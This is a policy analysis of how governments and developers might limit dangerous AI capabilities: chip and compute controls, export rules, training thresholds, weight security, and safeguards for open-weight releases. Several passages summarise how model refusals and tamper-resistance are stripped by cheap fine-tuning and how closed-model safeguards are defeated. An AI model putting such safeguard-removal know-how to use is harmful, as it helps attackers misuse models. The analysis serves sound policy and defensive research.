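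Export controls on spyware under the Wassenaar Arrangement can affect a company with an office and a sales team. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware firm Hacking Team, but hackers had already stolen and published much of its source code. The arrangement isn't legally binding, China doesn't belong to it, and it exempts software in the public domain. A similar rule for AI could restrict the sale of a closed hacking model to a foreign police force, but with the same exemption it would not apply to an openly released model such as GLM-5.3.

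Files for 3D-printed guns are another case of dangerous information that anyone can copy. In May 2013 the group Defense Distributed published plans for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made mostly of printed plastic. People downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to remove them, citing the arms-export rules that had once covered encryption, but copies had already reached file-sharing sites. American rules still require a licence to post many printable gun files online, but the files are easy to find.

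The designs have also improved. The FGC-9, which appeared in 2020, is a semi-automatic gun designed for people in countries with strict gun laws, and it needs no regulated gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar have used it. But a printed gun takes work to make and is useless without ammunition. Police can also arrest someone for having an illegal gun, no matter how many people have the file. With AI, they have that option only when the harm also depends on a physical object.

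### What nonproliferation can still achieve

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for applying nonproliferation to AI. It argues that rival powers, which cooperated to keep nuclear material from terrorists, have the same interest in keeping dangerous AI from them. It proposes three protections. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, so that only legitimate buyers get them. Companies would guard their model weights and research well enough to stop terrorists, though not necessarily a superpower's spies. Developers would build safeguards into their models.

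These measures sensibly target terrorists, who have fewer ways to get chips or steal weights than a large state has. Security that a superpower could defeat might still keep terrorists out. The proposal does not solve the problem of open-weight models, because guarding a company's weights achieves nothing once anyone can download them. It therefore depends on developers not releasing the weights of the most dangerous models.

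Toner has no objection in principle to any of the three protections, but thinks that trying to indefinitely keep an ability from spreading would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She favours limited efforts to delay its spread while defenders prepare. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that controls on chips may affect when people get an ability more than whether they do.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation delays the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and that a longer delay would require governments to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. They also call the approach brittle, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. This is a good argument against relying on controls alone, but a few months can help a lot if defenders use them, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview before the release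 of GLM-5.3. The same delay would help far less against a threat that takes years to prepare for, such as a new pathogen.

Controls also put off people with less skill or patience. How much this helps depends on who would have succeeded. Suppose that 90 unskilled people each have a 0.1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, and ten skilled people each have a 5 per cent chance. The expected number of successful attacks is

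$$90 \times 0.001 + 10 \times 0.05 = 0.59.$$

A control that stops all unskilled people and no skilled ones prevents 90 per cent of attempts but only about 15 per cent of expected attacks. The benefit is larger if a downloaded model would have made unskilled people nearly as capable as skilled ones, which is the main fear about AI.

Chemical weapons show that controls can be useful even when the basic knowledge is public. Chemists have known for decades how to make nerve agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons and provides for inspections of chemical plants, while exporting countries restrict sales of the ingredients. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts this system and the nuclear one as the strongest precedents for binding international rules on AI.

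Governments control biological materials in a similar way, though the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues that physical barriers protect the nuclear field in a way they don't protect biology or computer networks. Biology seems to me to lie between the nuclear field and software, because governments can at least monitor sales of DNA and equipment.

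Laws can also punish what people do with public information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions on the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped somebody commit a crime. A similar law could cover someone who removes a model's refusals and sells it to a terrorist group, without criminalizing everyone who downloads the original.

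### Which tools carry over

Oversight of large training runs is the nonproliferation tool that transfers best to AI. A frontier developer needs chips from a few suppliers, a great deal of electricity and a physical site, which others can find, so a government can set conditions before the model exists. This works only while dangerous abilities take that much computing to train, and governments will have to keep adjusting what they watch as the amount falls.

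Guarding weights is the closest equivalent to guarding nuclear material, but a single theft of weights can supply everyone. Guarding them also keeps an ability from the public only until somebody else publishes a comparable model. Even perfect security at Anthropic would have kept advanced exploit-building from the public for less than five months, because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 at the end of August. For a longer delay, governments would need every developer near the frontier to withhold comparable models, including developers in countries that see the request as a way to hold them back. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for much the same reason.

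Export licences and inspections offer no realistic way to recover weights that are already public. Websites can remove copies to make the weights harder to find, and hosting companies can refuse customers who use them for crime, but neither measure affects a person who has saved the file and runs the model at home. Governments can still control any materials this person needs, repair the systems the model might attack, and prosecute the person if they find evidence of a crime.

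## What can controls on chips and computing still achieve?

Governments can find and count data-centre chips, so they can still influence who trains the next frontier model. They have much less power over someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because that takes only an ordinary computer.

### Why governments focus on computing

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object with a limited capacity. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compute is easier to govern than the other inputs because it can be detected, measured and withheld from users, and because few companies supply it. These advantages weaken as AI requires less compute.

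A large AI data centre can draw more than 100 megawatts and needs building permits and heavy cooling. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. A gaming computer uses about as much electricity as a small heater, so nobody could tell from outside that it was running a language model.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. A cloud company can close a customer's account, but nobody can cut off a person who owns a graphics card this way. Regulators can also measure compute by counting chips and checking their specifications. This helps them find dangerous projects only if those projects use more compute than harmless ones, which is often true of training but not of running a small model.

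Of the features that make chips controllable, the concentration of suppliers lasts longest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia designs more than 90 per cent of data-centre graphics chips. Nvidia is also the main designer of gaming cards, so a government could impose conditions on new cards through the same company, but not on cards that people already own.

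Sastry and colleagues accept that finding every computer running a copy of a model would be extremely difficult. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from the controls.

### Export controls and checks on cloud customers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the aim as constraining military and commercial advances by potential adversary countries. The restrictions do not target criminals and terrorists in other countries.

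Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid the restrictions by renting the same chips in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A new rule narrowed this exception on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipments.

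Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Eight H100s can run a very large open-weight model, so a small group in Shanghai could rent enough chips to run one without coming near the threshold. The rule does not cover a group in London.

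Gaming cards are largely exempt from American export controls, according to IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* heise's *USA wants to heavily regulate the global AI market* reported that even the much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did not apply to private users or individual gaming cards. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world, and it also covered the weights of some advanced closed models, but not open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

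Export controls could still affect criminals indirectly. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a shortage of chips in China might delay the models that criminals download. Even with the controls, open-weight models trailed the leading models in hacking by only four to seven months in July 2026. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, which left Chinese companies able to rent chips abroad throughout.

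Checks on cloud customers are more relevant to small groups. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models. The November 2026 rule also gives data centres a reason to find out where a large customer's parent company is based. If companies checked every customer, however small, they could turn away some known criminals and give the police a name to investigate after an attack.

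Somebody renting eight chips for an evening looks like thousands of other customers. Criminals can use stolen identities, hijack other people's machines or choose a provider in a country with looser rules. Checking small customers also conflicts with Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small-scale computing alone. Customer checks would work best against a group that needs a lot of computing for months, and they can't stop someone from running a model on their own computer.

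### Chips that report where they are

Smugglers can move chips after a legal sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden destination. Possible checks include inspections, statements from the company that holds the chips, and signals from the chips themselves. On 13 November 2026, Congress was still considering the bill for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

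A trusted server can verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this.

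Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version of the Act allows "periodic" inspections, which might give a company time to move incriminating equipment off-site before inspectors arrive. That version covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, and would give the government up to a year after passage to impose the requirement.

Knowing a chip's location helps enforce a ban on chips in a particular country. The location does not show what the chip is doing, so it would not expose a criminal using a legally bought chip in a permitted country.

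Other proposals would limit what chips can do. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that can exchange data quickly only within a small group, which would make it hard to join thousands of them for a frontier training run. Another proposal would require several parties to approve a large run before it could start. Neither would stop someone from running a finished model on a single card.

Detecting misuse would require the chip to monitor its own work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that today's commercial chips have no trustworthy way to do this, because someone with full control of the computer can reset, forge or suppress the usage counters. A better design might be harder to tamper with, but the owner would have the chip at home and could keep attacking it indefinitely.

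### How a training threshold loses its meaning

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The threshold applies to training, so a person who downloads and runs the finished model does not cross it. Fine-tuning adds very little compute. The $40 run described earlier used about 3×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about 1/300,000 of the threshold.

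Many capable models also fall below the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, including DeepSeek-R1, by Epoch AI's estimate. A developer would have to train a 30-billion-weight model on about 56 trillion tokens to reach it. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold as risky, but someone has to notice first that they are dangerous.

The compute threshold is a proxy for dangerous ability, which is what lawmakers care about. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that fail because such a proxy stops working. This can happen quickly. If a government had set a limit in 2017 at the compute needed to reach 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a developer in 2021 could have reached the same accuracy with about a fortieth of that compute.

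A government would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same ability. The table starts with an ability that needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today. It assumes that better methods cut this requirement to a third each year and that the price of computing halves every two years, starting from the rental price used earlier.

| Years from now | Threshold needed (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the threshold |
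|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | $13 million |
| 2 | 1.1×10<sup>24</sup> | $700,000 |
| 4 | 1.2×10<sup>23</sup> | $39,000 |
| 6 | 1.4×10<sup>22</sup> | $2,100 |
| 8 | 1.5×10<sup>21</sup> | $120 |

At first, the regulator would deal with a small number of well-funded companies. After four years the rule would also cover university departments, and after eight, anyone with a good gaming card and a few months to spare. If small-scale training improves more slowly, by 2.1 times a year, the cost after eight years would be about $2,000, which many hobbyists could afford.

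If a government leaves the threshold where it is, ordinary models will cross it as developers spend more, and the regulator will have to examine more of them. Grok 4 was already trained with about 50 times the compute set by the EU threshold. A government can instead raise the threshold to follow the frontier, which keeps the number of regulated companies small but stops covering models whose abilities were once at the frontier.

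### RAND's comparison with ordinary work

A government could also try to limit the compute people use to run models. In a RAND study, Puri simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns with small models and examined whether such a limit could stop the attacks without disrupting legitimate work. Puri estimated that each of five ordinary jobs used more compute than any of the simulated attacks.

The table gives Puri's ranges for the five jobs. The two attack rows are rough calculations from the simulation's message counts, message lengths and model sizes, assuming two operations per weight for each token written.

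| Task | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a 20-person call centre's calls for 8 hours | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>14</sup> |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for 8 hours | 10<sup>14</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10<sup>16</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10<sup>17</sup>–10<sup>18</sup> |
| Training a recommendation system once | 10<sup>18</sup>–10<sup>19</sup> |
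| **Phishing campaign** | 10<sup>15</sup>–8×10<sup>17</sup> |
| **Disinformation campaign** | 10<sup>16</sup>–6×10<sup>17</sup> |

These figures do not support the claim that every job used more compute than every attack. The estimates for transcription and email screening are below almost the whole range for phishing. The email figure also seems to contain an arithmetic error. A thousand employees with 100 emails each, at 100 tokens per email, would produce ten million tokens, but Puri gives 800,000. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which is still well below the larger phishing campaigns.

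No limit on total computing could separate a criminal from a student, and this weaker claim is enough for Puri's argument about policy. A limit of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, low enough to stop all but the smallest phishing campaign, would also prevent a self-driving car from completing four hours of object recognition. Training one recommendation system takes more compute than either campaign. The gaming card assumed earlier could do the calculations for the largest phishing campaign in under three hours.

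Thresholds may still be useful for training. The EU's threshold is more than ten million times the computing used in the largest of these campaigns, and few ordinary projects come near it. A regulator could also set a low limit and exempt hospitals or car makers, but it would then need to license a huge number of organisations and check what they were doing.

Puri's comparison also leaves out hacking with large models, which can take far more compute. At the rental price used earlier, the $1,000 spent on each Firefox exploit would buy up to 8×10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about 80 times the highest estimate for the recommendation system. A limit might therefore hinder some hacking without affecting the five jobs in the table, but many legitimate businesses also spend $1,000 on computing.

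### Where a shortage of computing still helps

Defenders of controls reply that restricting compute limits the scale of an attack even if it doesn't prevent one. This is true when each victim requires more computation, as in a live telephone scam with a cloned voice. One graphics card can run only a limited number of conversations at once, while a data centre could run thousands.

The number of AI agents matters for hacking too. By the earlier rough estimate, a Mac would need about eleven days to generate the text for one Firefox exploit, even if it could run a capable enough model as fast as a much smaller one. Doing a thousand jobs of that size in a week would take nearly 1,600 of these Macs. Limited access to computing could therefore stop a small group from attacking many different programs at once.

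But an attacker can use one finished exploit against everyone who has the same unpatched program. Puri similarly argues that someone might design a pathogen with very little computing and that it could still cause catastrophic harm. Limited access to compute reduces the damage only where the attacker has to keep computing to cause more of it.

Controls can also delay the training of new models. If a developer is left with a fraction 1/*k* of the compute it would otherwise have, and better methods reduce the amount needed by a factor of *g* each year, the delay in years is roughly

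$$d = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}.$$

A developer with a tenth of the chips would fall about two years behind at *g* = 3, but only about nine months behind at *g* = 20. A value of 20 is plausible for a company that can copy from stronger models. These figures assume that the developer's hardware stays fixed and that it can't rent or smuggle in more. A criminal who only downloads models has to wait until the first capable developer publishes one.

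Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that governments may sometimes be right to buy time in this way, especially against abilities that greatly favour attackers. They want governments to watch for such abilities early. However, they note that some specialised biological models need little compute, so oversight of the biggest training runs could miss them.

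### Controlling gaming cards

The remaining option is to regulate the cards themselves. A government could require owners to register powerful cards, require manufacturers to build monitoring into new ones, or ban their sale to private buyers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers registration and a sales ban, but concludes that the drawbacks of restricting consumer cards would probably outweigh the benefits.

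The main concern there is that a country or company could secretly gather enough cards for a large AI project. This would be difficult because the project would need a conspicuous share of the world's supply. According to the same analysis, malicious people could still fine-tune and run models on a few cards. The case for exempting gaming cards therefore depends on tolerating this kind of misuse, which is what most concerns people worried about AI on home computers.

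Registering graphics cards would be technically simple and might help the police trace a large purchase, but it wouldn't stop a registered card from running a harmful model. Even for high-end AI chips, *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy* found wide discussion of registration but little research on its feasibility.

Monitoring could reveal more but would intrude much more on privacy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a chip that can inspect its owner's work would contain a government-mandated security weakness and might enable surveillance. Such chips might also push people towards an underground market. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that the strongest proposed controls provoke the most serious political objections.

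False alarms would be another problem. Suppose, as in the example near the beginning, that ten million people have suitable computers and ten of them are planning an attack. If the monitoring caught all ten but wrongly flagged one innocent owner in a thousand, the police would also have about 10,000 innocent people to investigate. A real system might do worse, because a fraudulent sales call can look much like an honest one.

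Any of these rules would also leave existing cards in circulation. An RTX 3090, first sold in 2020, can run a model released in August 2026. If owners retired 15 per cent of today's cards each year, 44 per cent would still be in use after five years, and people who wanted an uncontrolled card could buy one second-hand. To control these cards, a government would have to regulate private resale or recall cards from people who bought them legally. The rules would also have to cover Apple's computers, which can run large models without a separate graphics card.

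## Can the release of model weights be restricted or made safer?

A person can run a capable model at home only after someone has published or leaked its weights, and by then the developer has lost control of the copies. Any protection must therefore be in place before release or be built into the weights.

Most safeguards on closed models neither restrict the release of weights nor make it safer. Monitoring, user bans and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) all depend on controlling access, as AISI points out. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against written rules, according to The Next Web. A company that hosts an open-weight model can put such a filter in front of it, but someone running the model at home can leave it out.

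A model's trained refusals are stored in its weights, but further training can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which with the House select committee on China investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, says removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can instead try to stop a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some models on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

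The filter began with a simple word search, which approved about 92 per cent of the documents. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the rest. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents used in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

The researchers measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent. On a harder version, which never showed the model the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in other subjects did not measurably drop.

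The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier protections had survived. Each attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. That would cost about $140 at the rental price used earlier, or somewhat more because these chips are newer.

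Compute is therefore a weak barrier, and good training data is again probably harder to get. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its test, cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need dangerous material rather than a harmless substitute.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information at the time of use. They wrote 1,000 questions and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer, much as a web search would, and the models answered well. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can find the passage can read it without a model. That is true of a single fact, but a model can also explain an expert's paper to someone who wouldn't understand it alone.

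Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing goes wrong on a chosen topic, worked better against supplied text than filtering did. But it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no version withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

An unskilled person would get worse advice from a filtered model than from today's open-weight models. They could connect it to a search engine, but they would have to recognise which documents mattered. A group with a trained biologist could give the model the right papers, or collect the data that had been filtered out and retrain the model on it. If the group then shared the retrained model, the unskilled person could use it too.

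The method also works better against dangers that depend on facts found in a small share of the training text. It seems much less useful against bad behaviour in general, and other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Hacking would be especially hard to filter out. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) note in *The Next Mythos Moments* that advanced hacking ability emerges when developers train models as software engineers, so a developer might have to give up much of a model's programming skill to remove it.

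The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and weaker than other open models of their size. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing biology from the remaining training data, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

### Making a model hard to modify

Developers can also train a finished model so that later changes either fail to restore a dangerous ability or damage the whole model. To do this, they can simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights to withstand it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, by mid-2025 attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands.

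Early claims of success were hard to compare because each research team chose its own attacks and its own measure of harm. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test. It tries many training settings for each model and type of attack, because a defence that withstands one setting may fail at another. It also includes fine-tuning with no harmful purpose.

The evidence was still discouraging in November 2026. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current off-the-shelf protections typically fail across the range of changes a user might make. These changes include merging two models and quantising a model, which home users routinely do to save memory. A hobbyist who adapts a model for writing stories could therefore accidentally remove its protection, and anyone who downloads the adapted version would get an unprotected model.

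Current methods of training models to resist modification add perhaps a few hours of work for a determined group. They may stop an unskilled person who has only the original file, but only until someone posts a modified one.

### What a test before release has to show

A developer testing a closed model can count its filters as part of the protection, but tests of an open-weight model have to cover the modified versions attackers could make. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore treats testing after hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. OpenAI took this step with gpt-oss.

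Even a careful test gives only a lower limit on what a model might do. Casper and colleagues point out that a little extra training, or letting a model reason for longer, has raised some models' abilities well above those their developers advertised. Attackers may also find better methods after release. A developer might therefore leave a safety margin by withholding a model that comes close to the danger level.

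Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if regulators assume every safeguard will fail, the standard for clearing an open model could become prohibitively high. They want CAISI to develop separate tests for open models now, so that in a crisis officials have an alternative to banning them.

Testing a model after its release is too late to stop anyone from downloading it, but could help defenders anticipate attacks. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release.

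### Delayed, staged and vetted release

A developer can also release a model gradually. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps, from a version with 124 million weights in February to the full 1.5 billion in November, and looked for misuse between releases. This approach depends on detecting misuse, which is difficult when models run on private computers.

How long a delay needs to be depends on the danger. A few weeks may have been enough for the makers of important software to use Mythos, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, but not for preparing vaccines and stockpiles. A fixed delay for every model, such as the two weeks Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3, would therefore be too short for some dangers and needlessly long for many harmless models.

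Giving the weights only to vetted users preserves much of their value for research, but each recipient is another place from which they can leak. If 200 laboratories hold a copy and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but the weights leaked online after about a week. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting vetted researchers examine or fine-tune the model there, although the developer can then see their work and end their access.

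### Guarding weights that nobody has released

These choices don't matter if someone steals the weights and publishes them first. A 2024 RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, described 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and attacking the software that runs the model. It recommended keeping copies on a small number of closely watched systems and giving fewer people access to them.

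Large models take longer to steal if the company limits how fast data can leave its secure servers. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 TB at 16 bits per weight. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take about 18 days, during which staff may notice. A thief who first quantised the weights to 4 bits would need under five days. Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data in May 2025 as part of its protection against theft by non-state groups.

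California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The European Union's voluntary code of practice goes further and calls for protecting them against outside criminals and dishonest employees. It exempts any model less capable than one already available to download, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

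### Licensing and liability

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission to publish a dangerous model. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested treating AI models like new medicines, which makers must prove safe before selling. Licensing could stop a careless release by a company within the government's reach. Leicht and Phillips-Robins object that a process with unclear standards and contested legal authority would hold back innovation without reliably making anyone safer. They prefer to start with voluntary reviews.

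Liability would let developers decide what to publish but make them pay for some of the harm their models cause. This could encourage better testing without requiring an official to approve every model. But a victim would have to show that a particular model contributed to the harm, and a developer has no record of how its model is used on a home computer. Suing a developer in another country is slow and uncertain. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm is greatest.

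The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear whether a court would call a model defective because a criminal removed its refusals.

### The rules in late 2026

**United States.** No federal law requires permission to publish a model's weights. In early June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's newest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. According to The Next Web, the voluntary process has not covered open models so far.

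California's law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to get approval before releasing a model. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a small company could publish a powerful model without having to meet them.

Congress has been more concerned with Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's report of 20 November found that American companies adopt them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading models. The committee warned that adapted copies are very hard to trace because people can rename them and build them into other products. The report's twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and building an American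 open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

These recommendations deal mainly with dependence on China and hidden flaws in its models. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reported that Senator Tom Cotton gave similar reasons for a ban covering government contractors. Unlike contractors, criminals wouldn't obey such a ban. An American open-weight alternative as capable as the Chinese models would also be just as useful to them.

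The European Union's AI Act lets anyone publish weights but imposes duties on those who do. Developers of genuinely open models are exempt from some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above the training threshold described earlier. Above that threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

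People who modify a model at home mostly fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if they use more than about a third of the compute used to train the original model, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. A ministry spokesperson told reporters that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. One stated reason was the danger of non-state actors obtaining such tools.

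But open-source releases of restricted technology would get licences almost automatically. The controls also wouldn't cover online access or small versions that run on a user's own device. A successor to GLM-5.3 might therefore be easy to release, unless officials classed it as banned malicious-code technology.

ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases by 22 October. The draft is milder than some had expected. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

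### The case for openness

Open-weight models put pressure on the prices of closed ones. *Red Lines* found Chinese models selling for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Companies can also run open-weight models without sending private data to anyone else, which a hospital may value more than having the best model.

No provider can change or withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. This protects customers against government orders like the American ban on Mythos in June, which cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Openness also helps safety research. AISI needs access to weights to study models' internal processes, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study and attack them.

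Downloadable models also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face during a breach. Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. How much defenders benefit therefore depends on having the staff to use the model as well as being able to download it.

### Harm compared with what?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that critics should measure "marginal risk", the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They propose establishing what the threat is, how serious it was before the open model, how well existing defences work, what risk the model adds and how easily society could defend against that added risk. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and found that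 most did not cover all of these points.

This is a sensible standard. If a chatbot repeats instructions from a library book, withholding it protects nobody. For phishing, the main defences may be email filters and careful payment checks, which work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The trials of novices described earlier follow this logic by comparing people using AI with people using the internet.

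An open model adds less danger if criminals can already misuse a closed model of the same ability. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost any request. However, a closed model's developer can fix those weaknesses.

Marginal risk grows with a model's ability, so a low marginal risk in 2024 is weak evidence about the risk in 2026. An open model that writes slightly better phishing emails adds little risk, but one that builds working exploits gives unskilled attackers something they previously had to buy or do without. *Red Lines* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test described earlier, well above the experts' average.

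The choice of comparison can hide the gradual build-up that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Suppose each new open model makes attacks 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous one did. Every release looks minor, but after twelve of them the chance of success has more than tripled:

$$1.1^{12} \approx 3.1.$$

Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date. They would still need to account for any improvement in defences since then.

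The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. A real attack is stronger evidence of harm than a laboratory test. But withholding the weights might not have prevented this one, because DeepSeek also sells online access to its models.

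### What if only one country restricts releases?

The public gets an ability when the first developer publishes a model that has it. If $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n$ are the dates on which different developers would publish, the date that matters is

$$T = \min(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n).$$

A restriction on releasing model weights delays access to an ability only if it stops the developer who would have released first, and the delay lasts only until the next developer releases theirs. In the invented example below, two Chinese developers would release weights five and seven months after an ability first appears, an American developer after ten months, and a European one after fourteen.

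| Who withholds the weights | First public release | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 5 | None |
| The American developer | Month 5 | None |
| The first Chinese developer | Month 7 | 2 months |
| Both Chinese developers | Month 10 | 5 months |
| The Chinese and American developers | Month 14 | 9 months |

The real situation in 2026 resembled this example, since the strongest open-weight models for hacking came from China. An American ban on open releases would have done little to delay that threat, and it would have pushed American companies further towards Chinese models. A ban could still matter if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones.

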